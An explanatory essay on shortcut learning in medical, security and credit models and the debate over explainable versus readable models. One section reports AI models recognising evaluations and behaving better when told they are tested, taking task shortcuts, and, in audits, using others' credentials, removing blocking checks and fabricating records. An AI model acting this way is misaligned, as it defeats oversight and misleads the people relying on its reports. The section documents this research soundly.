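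*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models on 200 questions about images, without attaching the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models confidently described the non-existent image more than 60% of the time. When Gemini 3 Pro was repeatedly asked to diagnose missing medical images, its answers leaned towards disease and included heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

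The same team divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Each of the four models had an average ratio of 70% to 80% across six benchmarks. These ratios somewhat overstate the problem, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 70% of the time with images would have a ratio of 71% if it guessed at random without them.

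Asadi and colleagues took a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and trained it on the public questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that a model can score well on the benchmark without reading X-rays. It is weaker evidence that the other models did so, because they may not have learned the same patterns in the questions.

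Removing questions that models can answer without the image can bias a benchmark. Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. This kind of filter keeps questions whose wording leads models to a wrong answer, so the low score partly reflects the filter. *MedQA-MM* (2026) reports a similar drop for open models tested without images, from 54% on six medical benchmarks to 5% on a subset chosen to reduce shortcuts.

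Images matter much more on some other tests. On *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from online medical consultations in China, leading models scored between 23 and 35 on text alone, and adding the patients' images raised their scores by 14 to 20 points. So these models can use images, but a high score on a benchmark with images doesn't show that they used them.

### Erasing the lesion

Newer models still have this problem. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine of them, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Removing a whole image changes many things at once, so Gurram used editing software to paint over only the lesion, then asked the same question as before, such as whether there was a polyp. For comparison, Gurram also painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the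 lesion intact.

The models detected most real lesions, but they also reported 41% to 62% of the erased ones as present. The likely cue is the question itself, because in the models' training data a question that names a finding usually comes with an image that shows it. The models still made some use of the images. They answered "absent" or referred the case to a doctor 27 to 47 percentage points more often when the lesion was erased than when the edit was elsewhere. A model that relied entirely on the lesion would show a difference of 100 points.

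Some of the models' apparent errors may have been correct, because the editing software may have left traces of disease behind. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images Gurram had edited, still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings mostly supported the edits. The leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, compared with 1% for a small model that Gurram had trained on edited images.

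That small model did far better than the others on the erased lesions, but external validation showed that it missed all 48 cases of pneumothorax in images from a new source. The erasure test had been built to catch false alarms, so it did not reveal these misses. Gurram traced them partly to the first stage of training, which had included only four images of the condition. After retraining with more examples, the model found 53 of 100 cases in new patients.

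### Attack detectors and the campus network

In computer security, the problem often starts with how researchers obtain examples of attacks. They usually generate these themselves, and the equipment they use can leave a signature in the data. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. In one of their own experiments, on detecting malicious Android apps, the harmless apps came mainly from Google's store and the malicious ones from other markets. One of the features that best identified a harmless app was the web address of Google's store.

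*In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes a failure of this kind and a repair that worked. The researchers trained models to detect brute-force attacks, in which a program tries one password after another. Small computers around the campus of the University of California, Santa Barbara, generated the training data, which included both normal traffic and attacks. Four types of model reached a perfect F1 score of 1.0 on this data but scored between 0.56 and 0.66 on traffic from commercial cloud networks, mostly because they raised false alarms.

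A fall from a training score could be due to ordinary memorisation. To check, the team used Trustee, a tool that approximates a black box with a small decision tree. In all four cases, the tree's first branch tested whether a packet's time-to-live value was 63 or less, and this test alone separated nearly all the attacks from the normal traffic. Time-to-live is a counter that each router reduces by one, so that lost packets eventually expire. Because of how the campus network was laid out, almost all the computers sending normal traffic had the same value, and the models treated any other value as a sign of attack.

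The team collected new data from a more varied set of computers, but F1 on the cloud traffic rose only to between 0.61 and 0.78. Trustee now pointed to another shortcut, the amount of data that the attacked server would initially accept. For the third dataset, the team changed how the attack program connected to the server and added more varied normal traffic. F1 on the cloud traffic then reached 0.92 to 0.95, while F1 on the training data fell slightly, to between 0.88 and 0.97.

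Knowing the cue helped Beltiukov and colleagues repair the models. When they instead doubled the data from the original set-up, F1 on the cloud traffic stayed between 0.51 and 0.57. The repaired models still did not handle every change well. On a different attack program, their average F1 was about 0.85 until the team retrained them with examples from it.

The same counter can be almost harmless elsewhere. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched for shortcuts in 19 public datasets of encrypted traffic, where the task is to identify the application, type of activity or malware behind a connection. They started from the data rather than a model, measuring how strongly each packet field was associated with the label and then asking whether the field had any sensible connection to the task. For six datasets, they also hid the suspicious fields and measured accuracy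 again.

Blanking the time-to-live value changed the accuracy of their main neural network by less than 1.5 percentage points on each of the six datasets. Network addresses and port numbers mattered more. On one dataset, which mixed ordinary traffic with traffic sent through virtual private networks, blanking them reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 83.1%. Hiding some other fields raised accuracy slightly. The models were trained and tested on data from the same dataset, so these results don't show how they would do on a new network. Wang and colleagues argue against removing suspicious fields for every task. A server's name, for example, may be a legitimate clue to an application but an unreliable clue to malware, because malware writers can change it.

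### Why cases from finance are harder to document

Most of the cases above came to light because outsiders could obtain the data or query the model themselves. In lending and fraud detection, they can rarely do either. Banks keep customer records confidential and treat their models as trade secrets. Publishing the cues a fraud detector relies on would also help criminals avoid it. Even the bank can't detect some errors, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

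The cases that do become public tend to come from regulators and concern fairness. In July 2025, the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over matters that included its automated underwriting. One input to Earnest's model was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which reflects how other students repaid their loans. The attorney general alleged that using this rate disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The case is a documented dispute over a questionable cue, but it does not show that the model scored well in testing and then predicted badly.

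### How each fault came to light

In the medical and security cases, researchers usually first noticed a problem when they tested the model on new data or deliberately changed its input. Explanation methods then helped identify the cue in several cases, and were most useful in the campus network case. People can also find a fault by reading a simple model directly, as they did with a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The cases are not a random sample, because many of the researchers were looking for shortcuts and chose tests that would reveal the kind they suspected.

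| Case | Original result | Suspected or confirmed cue | Result of the check | How the fault was found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on X-rays (Zech and colleagues) | AUROC 0.931 | Which institution took the image | 0.815 at a new institution | External validation, then a test of whether images reveal their source |
| Hip fracture on X-rays (Badgeley and colleagues) | AUROC 0.78 | Patient traits, scanner and hospital procedures | 0.52 | Test set balanced on those variables |
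| COVID-19 on X-rays (DeGrave and colleagues) | AUROC close to 1 | Text markers and image edges | 0.7 to 0.8 at other hospitals | External validation, then saliency maps and edited images |
| Pneumonia in children (Vangala and colleagues) | Balanced accuracy 0.992 | File properties | 0.496 on the official test set | Classifier given no image, then a test on differently distributed data |
| Dementia from speech (Liu and colleagues) | High accuracy on recordings | Probably recording conditions | Nearly 100% on silence | Altered input: speech removed |
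| Dysarthria from speech (Jouaiti and Ma) | F1 0.87 | Probably recording conditions, including loudness | 0.90 on silence | Altered input, then feature attribution |
| Questions that need an image, GPT-5 (Gu and colleagues) | 66.3% correct | Answer options, possibly memorised questions | 37.7% without the image | Altered input: image removed |
| Chest X-ray questions (Asadi and colleagues) | Benchmark meant to test image reading | Patterns in the questions | Text-only model beat radiologists | Model trained without images |
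| Lesions in medical images, nine models (Gurram) | Most real lesions detected | Probably the wording of the question | 41% to 62% of erased lesions reported as present | Altered input: lesion erased |
| Password attacks (Beltiukov and colleagues) | F1 1.0 on training data | Time-to-live value | 0.56 to 0.66 on cloud networks | External validation, then an explanation method |
| Encrypted traffic, one dataset (Wang and colleagues) | 88.5% correct | Network addresses and ports | 83.1% with these blanked | Statistical screening of the data, then altered input |

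## The view that models must be explained because tests are incomplete

Researchers caught the faults in these cases by checking something the original score left out. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that for many tasks nobody can think of everything worth checking, so people need some way to see how a model reaches its outputs.

### From unwritten goals to explanations

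As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. People want more from a system than accuracy. They want it to be safe and fair and to pursue the right objective, and nobody can write these goals down in full.
2. Developers can only train and test a model against what they have written down.
3. A model can therefore fail on the unwritten goals while its scores stay high.
4. A person who can see the reasoning behind an output can check it against the unwritten goals too.
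5. So where such a failure would matter, people should be able to get an explanation.

In support of the first premise, Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that nobody can list every test a partly self-driving car must pass to be safe, or every factor that might make a credit model discriminatory. *Importance of Interpretability* describes a lender that trains a model to minimise defaults but also has a duty not to discriminate. The loss function includes only defaults, so training will favour a discriminatory model if it predicts defaults slightly better.

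Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for that. They can do the same for chance variation in a test score, which shrinks as the number of test cases grows. But adding cases doesn't fix a test that leaves out a goal, as the test of the model that predicted patients' costs left out their health.

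### Five scenarios and some exemptions

Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate incompleteness with five scenarios, which don't all support the conclusion equally well.

The scenario about scientific understanding supports this view almost by definition, because the explanation is itself what scientists are after. They want knowledge, but knowledge has no complete definition that a model could optimise, so the best they can do is ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge.

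In the safety scenario, developers can't test a complex system in every situation it will meet, even if its goal is easy to state, such as "don't hit anyone". If driving scenes differed in only 30 yes-or-no features, such as rain, glare or a child near the kerb, there would be more than a billion combinations.

In the ethics scenario, people want a fair model, but their idea of fairness is too abstract to encode. Even if they protect particular groups, they may miss a bias they never considered. For example, word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, contained a gender bias that nobody intended and that researchers noticed only later.

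A mismatched objective stands in for the real goal but omits part of it. A clinical system might choose the treatment that best controls cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking it. An engineer may ask a model to predict engine failures when the real aim is to build a better car.

The last scenario is a trade-off between goals, such as privacy and accuracy. Even when both are defined exactly, people may not know how much of one they must give up for the other, and may have to decide case by case. This scenario supports the argument least, because even if an explanation shows what a compromise gives up, someone still has to decide whether to accept it.

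Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt some systems from the need for explanation, including ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They exempt a system if a bad result has no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it even though it isn't perfect. Collision avoidance can qualify only for the second reason, since a failure could kill hundreds of people.

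If a record of real use can exempt a system on which hundreds of lives depend from having to be explained, then high stakes alone don't create a need for explanation, and a medical model could in principle earn the same exemption. In practice, that depends on how long its record stays relevant. Hospitals replace scanners, change treatments and see new kinds of patients, and each change makes past results a less reliable guide to how the model will perform.

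### When the test and the task come apart

Lipton had made a similar diagnosis a year earlier, after looking for what demands for interpretability had in common. The usual scores depend only on a model's predictions and the correct labels. If people still want an interpretation after seeing the scores, they presumably want something that predictions and labels don't capture. For example, a hiring model should find productive staff and be ethical and legal, but developers usually can't optimise for ethics or legality directly.

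Using a model can also change the behavior it was trained on. Lipton gives the example of credit scoring, where borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without spending more. This raises their score but doesn't make them more able to repay. A test on past borrowers can't show how future ones will behave once they know what raises their score.

This example doesn't clearly favour explanation, though. FICO, a large US credit-scoring company, uses a relatively simple type of model and cites interpretability as a reason, yet borrowers still manipulate their scores. *Importance of Interpretability* counts manipulation as a reason to avoid interpretability in some cases, because an applicant who learns that a third credit card lowers the score can cancel the card and get a new one after getting the loan.

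The demand for explanations is also weak evidence that they are needed, because people may want reassurance. Lipton notes that if trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, people should be able to trust a sufficiently accurate model without it being interpretable. He also warns that preferring transparent models may be a concession to institutions' bias against new methods, and could mean giving up better health care.

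### What a security analyst needs from an alarm

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a more practical argument in *Outside the Closed World*, their 2010 critique of machine learning for detecting network intrusions. Many such detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when traffic departs from it. But unusual traffic is often harmless. If a computer sends out a lot of data at night, someone may be stealing files, or the machine may be running a backup, and an analyst has to find out which. Sommer and Paxson called this difference between what a detector reports and what that means in practice a semantic gap.

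Because attacks are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms, as the lung model did at hospital B, and analysts have limited time to check them. The right response also depends on the cause, since a stolen password calls for a reset, while an infected machine may have to come off the network. If the detectors trained on the Santa Barbara campus had shown that an alarm was based on a packet's time-to-live value, an analyst could have dismissed it in seconds.

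This argument would hold even if the tests were complete, because if a detector gave no reasons for its alarms, the analyst would still have most of the work to do. But the argument applies only where a person has to act on the output, and it calls for a reason for each alarm, which is much less than an explanation of the whole model.

### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the incompleteness argument a more ambitious form. Because models with the same score can work very differently, they argue, studying the mechanism is a way of evaluating a model, as long as the resulting claims meet three scientific standards:

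- **Falsifiable.** A targeted test could prove the claim wrong. Developers need this to repair a known fault, because otherwise they can't tell whether they have found its cause.
- **Reproducible.** The method finds the same mechanism each time, including on inputs unlike the training data. This matters when outputs look fine but may rest on faulty reasoning.
- **Predictive.** The claim says in advance how the model will behave in new conditions, so that developers can look for failures before users meet them.

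Pfungst's account of Clever Hans was predictive in this sense, since it told him how to make the horse give a wrong answer.

Lee and colleagues show how hard this is with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The model has to choose a gender in Spanish, and it chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that researchers find a unit that triggers the masculine form. The unit might respond to doctors, which would mean the model is inferring gender from a profession, or it might respond to men, which would be harmless. Both readings fit all the training data, so repeating the experiment on that data can't show which is right. Researchers need sentences for which the two readings predict different results, such as one about a male nurse.

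So even people who inspect the inside of a model end up testing it on new data. The inspection gives them a reason to choose that particular test.

Lee and colleagues admit that none of the four families of current methods they rate meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that experts have defined, then base the answer on them. Attention maps show which parts of the input a model weights most heavily. Probing trains a small classifier to test whether the internal activity contains a given piece of information.

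| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

In one of the successes the paper cites, Koh and colleagues improved a model's assessments of knee arthritis by letting experts correct its intermediate predictions. But that requires concepts chosen by experts, which are hard to transfer to other tasks. In one of the failures, Kissane and colleagues found a feature for refusing requests in a model's activity on chat-style text, but it didn't carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. The ratings are the team's own judgements, but they matter because the team argues for interpretation. For now, the paper better supports improving these methods than requiring them.

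### General-purpose models, and models that recognise a test

A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and act on a user's behalf, so it needs far more testing than a pneumonia model, which has one task and whose developers can state most of what they want from it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that general-purpose systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for training but don't design the mechanisms that result. They therefore struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out, and can find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards, only by trying them. He adds that companies avoid these models in some high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because they can't fully set limits on the errors.

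Amodei is especially concerned that a model might deceive its developers, which would make its outward behaviour poor evidence. He compares testing such a model to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants a kind of MRI scan for AI that would reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive. In April 2025, he expected such a scan to exist within five to ten years. He opposed making scans compulsory at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. His company, Anthropic, hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, so he was not a neutral judge of its promise.

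Evidence that models recognise tests has since made the worry more concrete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This makes it harder to assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it, although a model can consider the possibility without believing it or behaving differently because of it.

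In an informal experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to elicit a shortcut, and the model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The author, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

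Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether a model heeds warnings it comes across during a task, and the real cases came from logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test. The gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models said in their reasoning that they were being tested.

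The likely reason is that models often misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they inferred that it was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task. In the second case, the warning may have looked like one of the planted instructions. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing what they told a model. Telling it only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose shifted its results strongly in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

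These results add a problem that Doshi-Velez and Kim did not discuss. Their argument concerns goals that developers can't write into a test. OpenAI did write a test for heeding warnings, but the result still misrepresented how the models behaved in use.

### Does it follow that models must be explained?

If no set of tests is complete, a buyer needs something beyond the score, but it doesn't follow that explanations will provide it. Doshi-Velez and Kim make the weaker claim that explanations are "one of ways to ensure that effects of gaps in problem formalization are ...".

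Most of their own scenarios have other remedies. A hospital that has been predicting cost can predict illness instead. Researchers have also defined parts of fairness and privacy exactly, which Doshi-Velez and Kim say allowed rigorous work on both without needing interpretability. Lipton expects richer performance measures to close some of the gaps, though probably not for fairness, where people struggle to define success precisely.

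Developers can look for safety failures outside their fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work, and fabricating records. An auditor can establish all of this from a model's actions, without knowing the computation behind them.

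The fourth premise, that people can check a model's reasoning against unwritten goals, also requires an explanation that is faithful to the model and covers situations nobody tested. Explaining single decisions won't solve the safety problem, because a developer who can't test a billion driving scenes can't read a billion explanations either. The developer needs an explanation of the whole model. A short list of rules provides one, but large networks are much harder to explain. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Reading the labels of 30 million features at one a second, without a break, would take 347 days. Anthropic uses an AI system to help label them, but someone then has to check that system's work.

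Defenders can answer that the alternatives also depend on somebody knowing what to check, as with the scanner's tag, and that an explanation can help them find it. *Importance of Interpretability* describes a hypothetical self-driving car that recognises bicycles mainly by their two wheels. Once the developers learn this, they can test the car on bicycles with bags hanging over the wheels, a case they might never have thought of. The reader of an explanation also doesn't need a complete definition of fairness. A lawyer who saw that a loan model's inputs included the average default rate at an applicant's college could ask which groups attend those colleges. Defenders can therefore argue that explanations improve testing without claiming that explanations can replace it.

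Amodei replies that looking inside a model provides an independent check. Training rewards good behaviour, so a model may learn to appear well-behaved without being so, and it could pass further behavioural tests in the same way. He wants interpretability to serve as a test set for alignment that training has not contaminated. It would need the same protection as any other test set, because the check loses its independence if developers train a model to produce reassuring internal readings, or consult the readings too often while adjusting the model.

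The study by Hsu and Arnesen gives some support to both sides. Comparing the test with real use was enough to show that the test was misleading. Hsu and Arnesen then found a possible explanation in the models' written reasoning, and an experiment that changed the stated purpose supported it. But written reasoning is a fragile source of explanations. Monitors commonly read it to judge what a model is planning, and AISI warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

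Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for experiments to test whether explanations find faults that nobody suspected. They prefer evidence from real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. The explanation should lead to a measurable gain, such as more errors caught or less discrimination, and researchers should compare that gain with the help people get from explanations written by other people. They also accept cheaper experiments, in which volunteers use an explanation to predict what the model will output. By these standards, seeming convincing is not enough to show that an explanation can reveal faults the tests missed.

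## The view that high-stakes models should be understandable by construction

Developers can avoid unfaithful explanations by choosing a model that people can read directly. Some researchers argue that high-stakes decisions should rely only on such models, and their best-known example comes from a study of pneumonia.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors. But the researchers chose logistic regression for use with patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

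Another method in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would send asthma patients home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

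The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, which they could have fixed, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients. They were more worried about what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment, and a network might then predict a lower risk for them. With logistic regression, the researchers could find a suspicious weight and change it, so they accepted the lower AUROC.

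A held-out test would not have revealed the danger, because the same hospitals had treated the test patients in the same way. Caruana (2017) later said in a talk that even a test AUROC of 0.95, with data on a million patients, would not make a medical model safe to use. He said an expert must first be able to understand and edit it.

### An additive model that experts can edit

Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of its datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features each. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. If p is the predicted probability of death, the model is

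log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression has the same form without the pairs, but its curves must be straight lines, while those in a GA2M can bend. The curve for age, for example, is flat up to 50 and rises steeply between 66 and 90. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, one for each feature plus ten pairs, and a doctor can view each one as a graph or a heat map.

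Because the terms add up, an expert can change one without touching the others. In an invented example, a patient's total is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and the asthma term contributes −0.5 of it. Setting that term to zero raises the total to −1.7 and the risk to 15%. The expert could also redraw the term so that asthma adds to the risk. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because correlated features such as wheezing might take over part of the pattern. Either way, the test score will probably fall a little, since the pattern holds among the test patients too.

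The GA2M did learn that asthma lowers risk. Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Researchers on the original project had noticed neither pattern. The heart-rate graph showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the database stored every normal rate as zero.

The GA2M was readable without being less accurate. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest, both of which are black boxes that combine many decision trees. Logistic regression had 0.843. The original neural networks had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M.

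On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the GA2M again matched boosted trees (0.783 and 0.784). But the model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read, so Caruana and colleagues examined the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. Every prediction was still an exact sum of its terms, but the model as a whole would fail Lipton's strict test of transparency.

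### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a forceful general case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases, because if an explanation always matched the black box, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its readers can't tell which cases it gets wrong.

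Even an explanation that predicts a model's outputs well can give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model estimates the risk of rearrest from age and criminal record, but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the US data that Rudin has studied, so an explanation could reproduce most of the model's outputs with a rule about race. A defendant would then be told, wrongly, that the model used race.

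Rudin's argument works well against explanations that imitate a whole model, but "must be wrong" is too strong for partial ones. The statement "this model ignores the seriousness of the charge" can be true even though it couldn't replace the model. Rudin allows for this by suggesting that people call such results summaries of a model's predictions rather than explanations.

She objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a model uses, but not how it uses them. In her example, a photograph's map for "Siberian husky" is almost identical to its map for "transverse flute". The maps tend to highlight edges whatever the answer, so they could look convincing even for a model that is always wrong. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct answer hide this problem.

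Black boxes are also hard to combine with facts outside the data. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the charge suggests, but can't tell how far to adjust a risk estimate without knowing what went into it. A scoring system makes this easier because the judge can see how much each factor counts and which factors are left out. Rudin helped to develop a system with five lines, including one that adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24 and one that subtracts a point for release at 40 or over. A total of −1 means a 12% risk of arrest within three years, and a total of 4 means 95%.

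Finally, Rudin argues that complicated models make data-entry mistakes more likely. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in decisions about bail and parole.

### COMPAS and a list of three rules

COMPAS estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Courts had used it to assess more than a million people by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Rudin says COMPAS has more than 130 inputs and concludes that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms would contain an error. With 130 inputs and independent errors, the share would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

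That calculation probably uses too many inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, said that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern a defendant's needs and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, list 26 questionnaire items behind each of the two main risk scores. In their reply to the company, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they accepted that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 items. The company may have arrived at six by counting each group of answers as one input. About 23% of forms would contain an error if there were 26 entries, and about 6% if there were six.

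The 1% rate is also an assumption, and many typing errors wouldn't change a decision. But some defendants have received wrong COMPAS scores because of errors in their criminal records. Errors can affect simple tools too. Rudin and colleagues mention that an error in another scoring system, which may have been transparent, led to the release of a person who then committed a murder.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS fits in a few lines. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is

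1. male and aged 18 to 20, or
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
3. any age with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm named CORELS found this list by minimising

share of training cases wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that the developer would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases to earn its place.

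*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, compares such lists with COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. Over ten test splits, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between splits. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid nearly matched COMPAS with a formula that used only age and number of prior convictions. They also found that people with little or no criminal justice expertise predicted recidivism as well as COMPAS.

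The company objected that the two-factor formula had not been externally validated. The comparison with the rule lists also lacked external validation, because CORELS trained them on other defendants from the same county, which may have given them an advantage over COMPAS. All these methods are wrong about a third of the time, so their similar accuracy may mostly reflect how hard rearrest is to predict, though the company took it as confirmation that COMPAS works.

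COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is complex. Its documentation describes a weighted sum, which people could read if the company published the weights. COMPAS is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against neural networks.

The secrecy of COMPAS's formula has caused confusion. The news organisation ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher scores even after accounting for factors such as criminal history. Its analysis assumed that the score falls in a straight line with age, as the formula in the company's guide implies. Rudin and colleagues found that the Florida scores don't fit a straight line. This undermines ProPublica's conclusion but doesn't prove the opposite. The company replied that the formula in its guide was informal, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the real one.

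### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin gives a general reason to expect results like the one in Florida. She argues that when many models score about equally well (the Rashomon effect), at least one of them is probably simple.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives the argument a geometric form. The good models form a region, and the distance between two models is how much their predictions differ. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, then any ball of radius δ inside the region contains a simple model, because the model at its centre has one within δ. That simple model is good because it lies in the region. If 20 separate balls fit inside the region, it must contain at least 20 good simple models. A larger region fits more balls and so holds more good simple models.

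Noise helps explain why the region is often large. If borrowers with identical records sometimes repay and sometimes default, no model can predict every case. A very flexible model will fit chance variation in the training data and do worse on new borrowers. Developers then turn to simpler models, many of which perform about equally well.

Credit data from a 2018 competition fit this account. FICO, the credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's group entered an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin and colleagues reported that this model was 73.8% accurate, compared with 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network and about 72% for a decision tree with seven endpoints. The models relied on different information. Scrambling one measure of debt raised logistic regression's error by 23% but made no difference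 to the additive model.

The argument fails if no simple model is nearly as accurate as the complex ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet that had almost the same accuracy, but no short list of rules about pixels would come close to that accuracy. Finding many black-box models that perform equally well is therefore not enough to show that a readable model would do as well.

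### What readability costs on tables of data

Breiman, who named the Rashomon effect, believed that accuracy usually requires complex models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that Breiman was comparing black boxes with linear models and with decision trees built by 1980s algorithms, which did not search for the best tree. Modern computers can find much better small trees. She maintains that very simple models do about as well as black boxes on most problems with noisy outcomes and tabular data, which have a row for each case and a column for each meaningful feature, such as age or debt.

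She also thinks comparisons on a fixed dataset undervalue readable models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models with the engineers and correcting the data.

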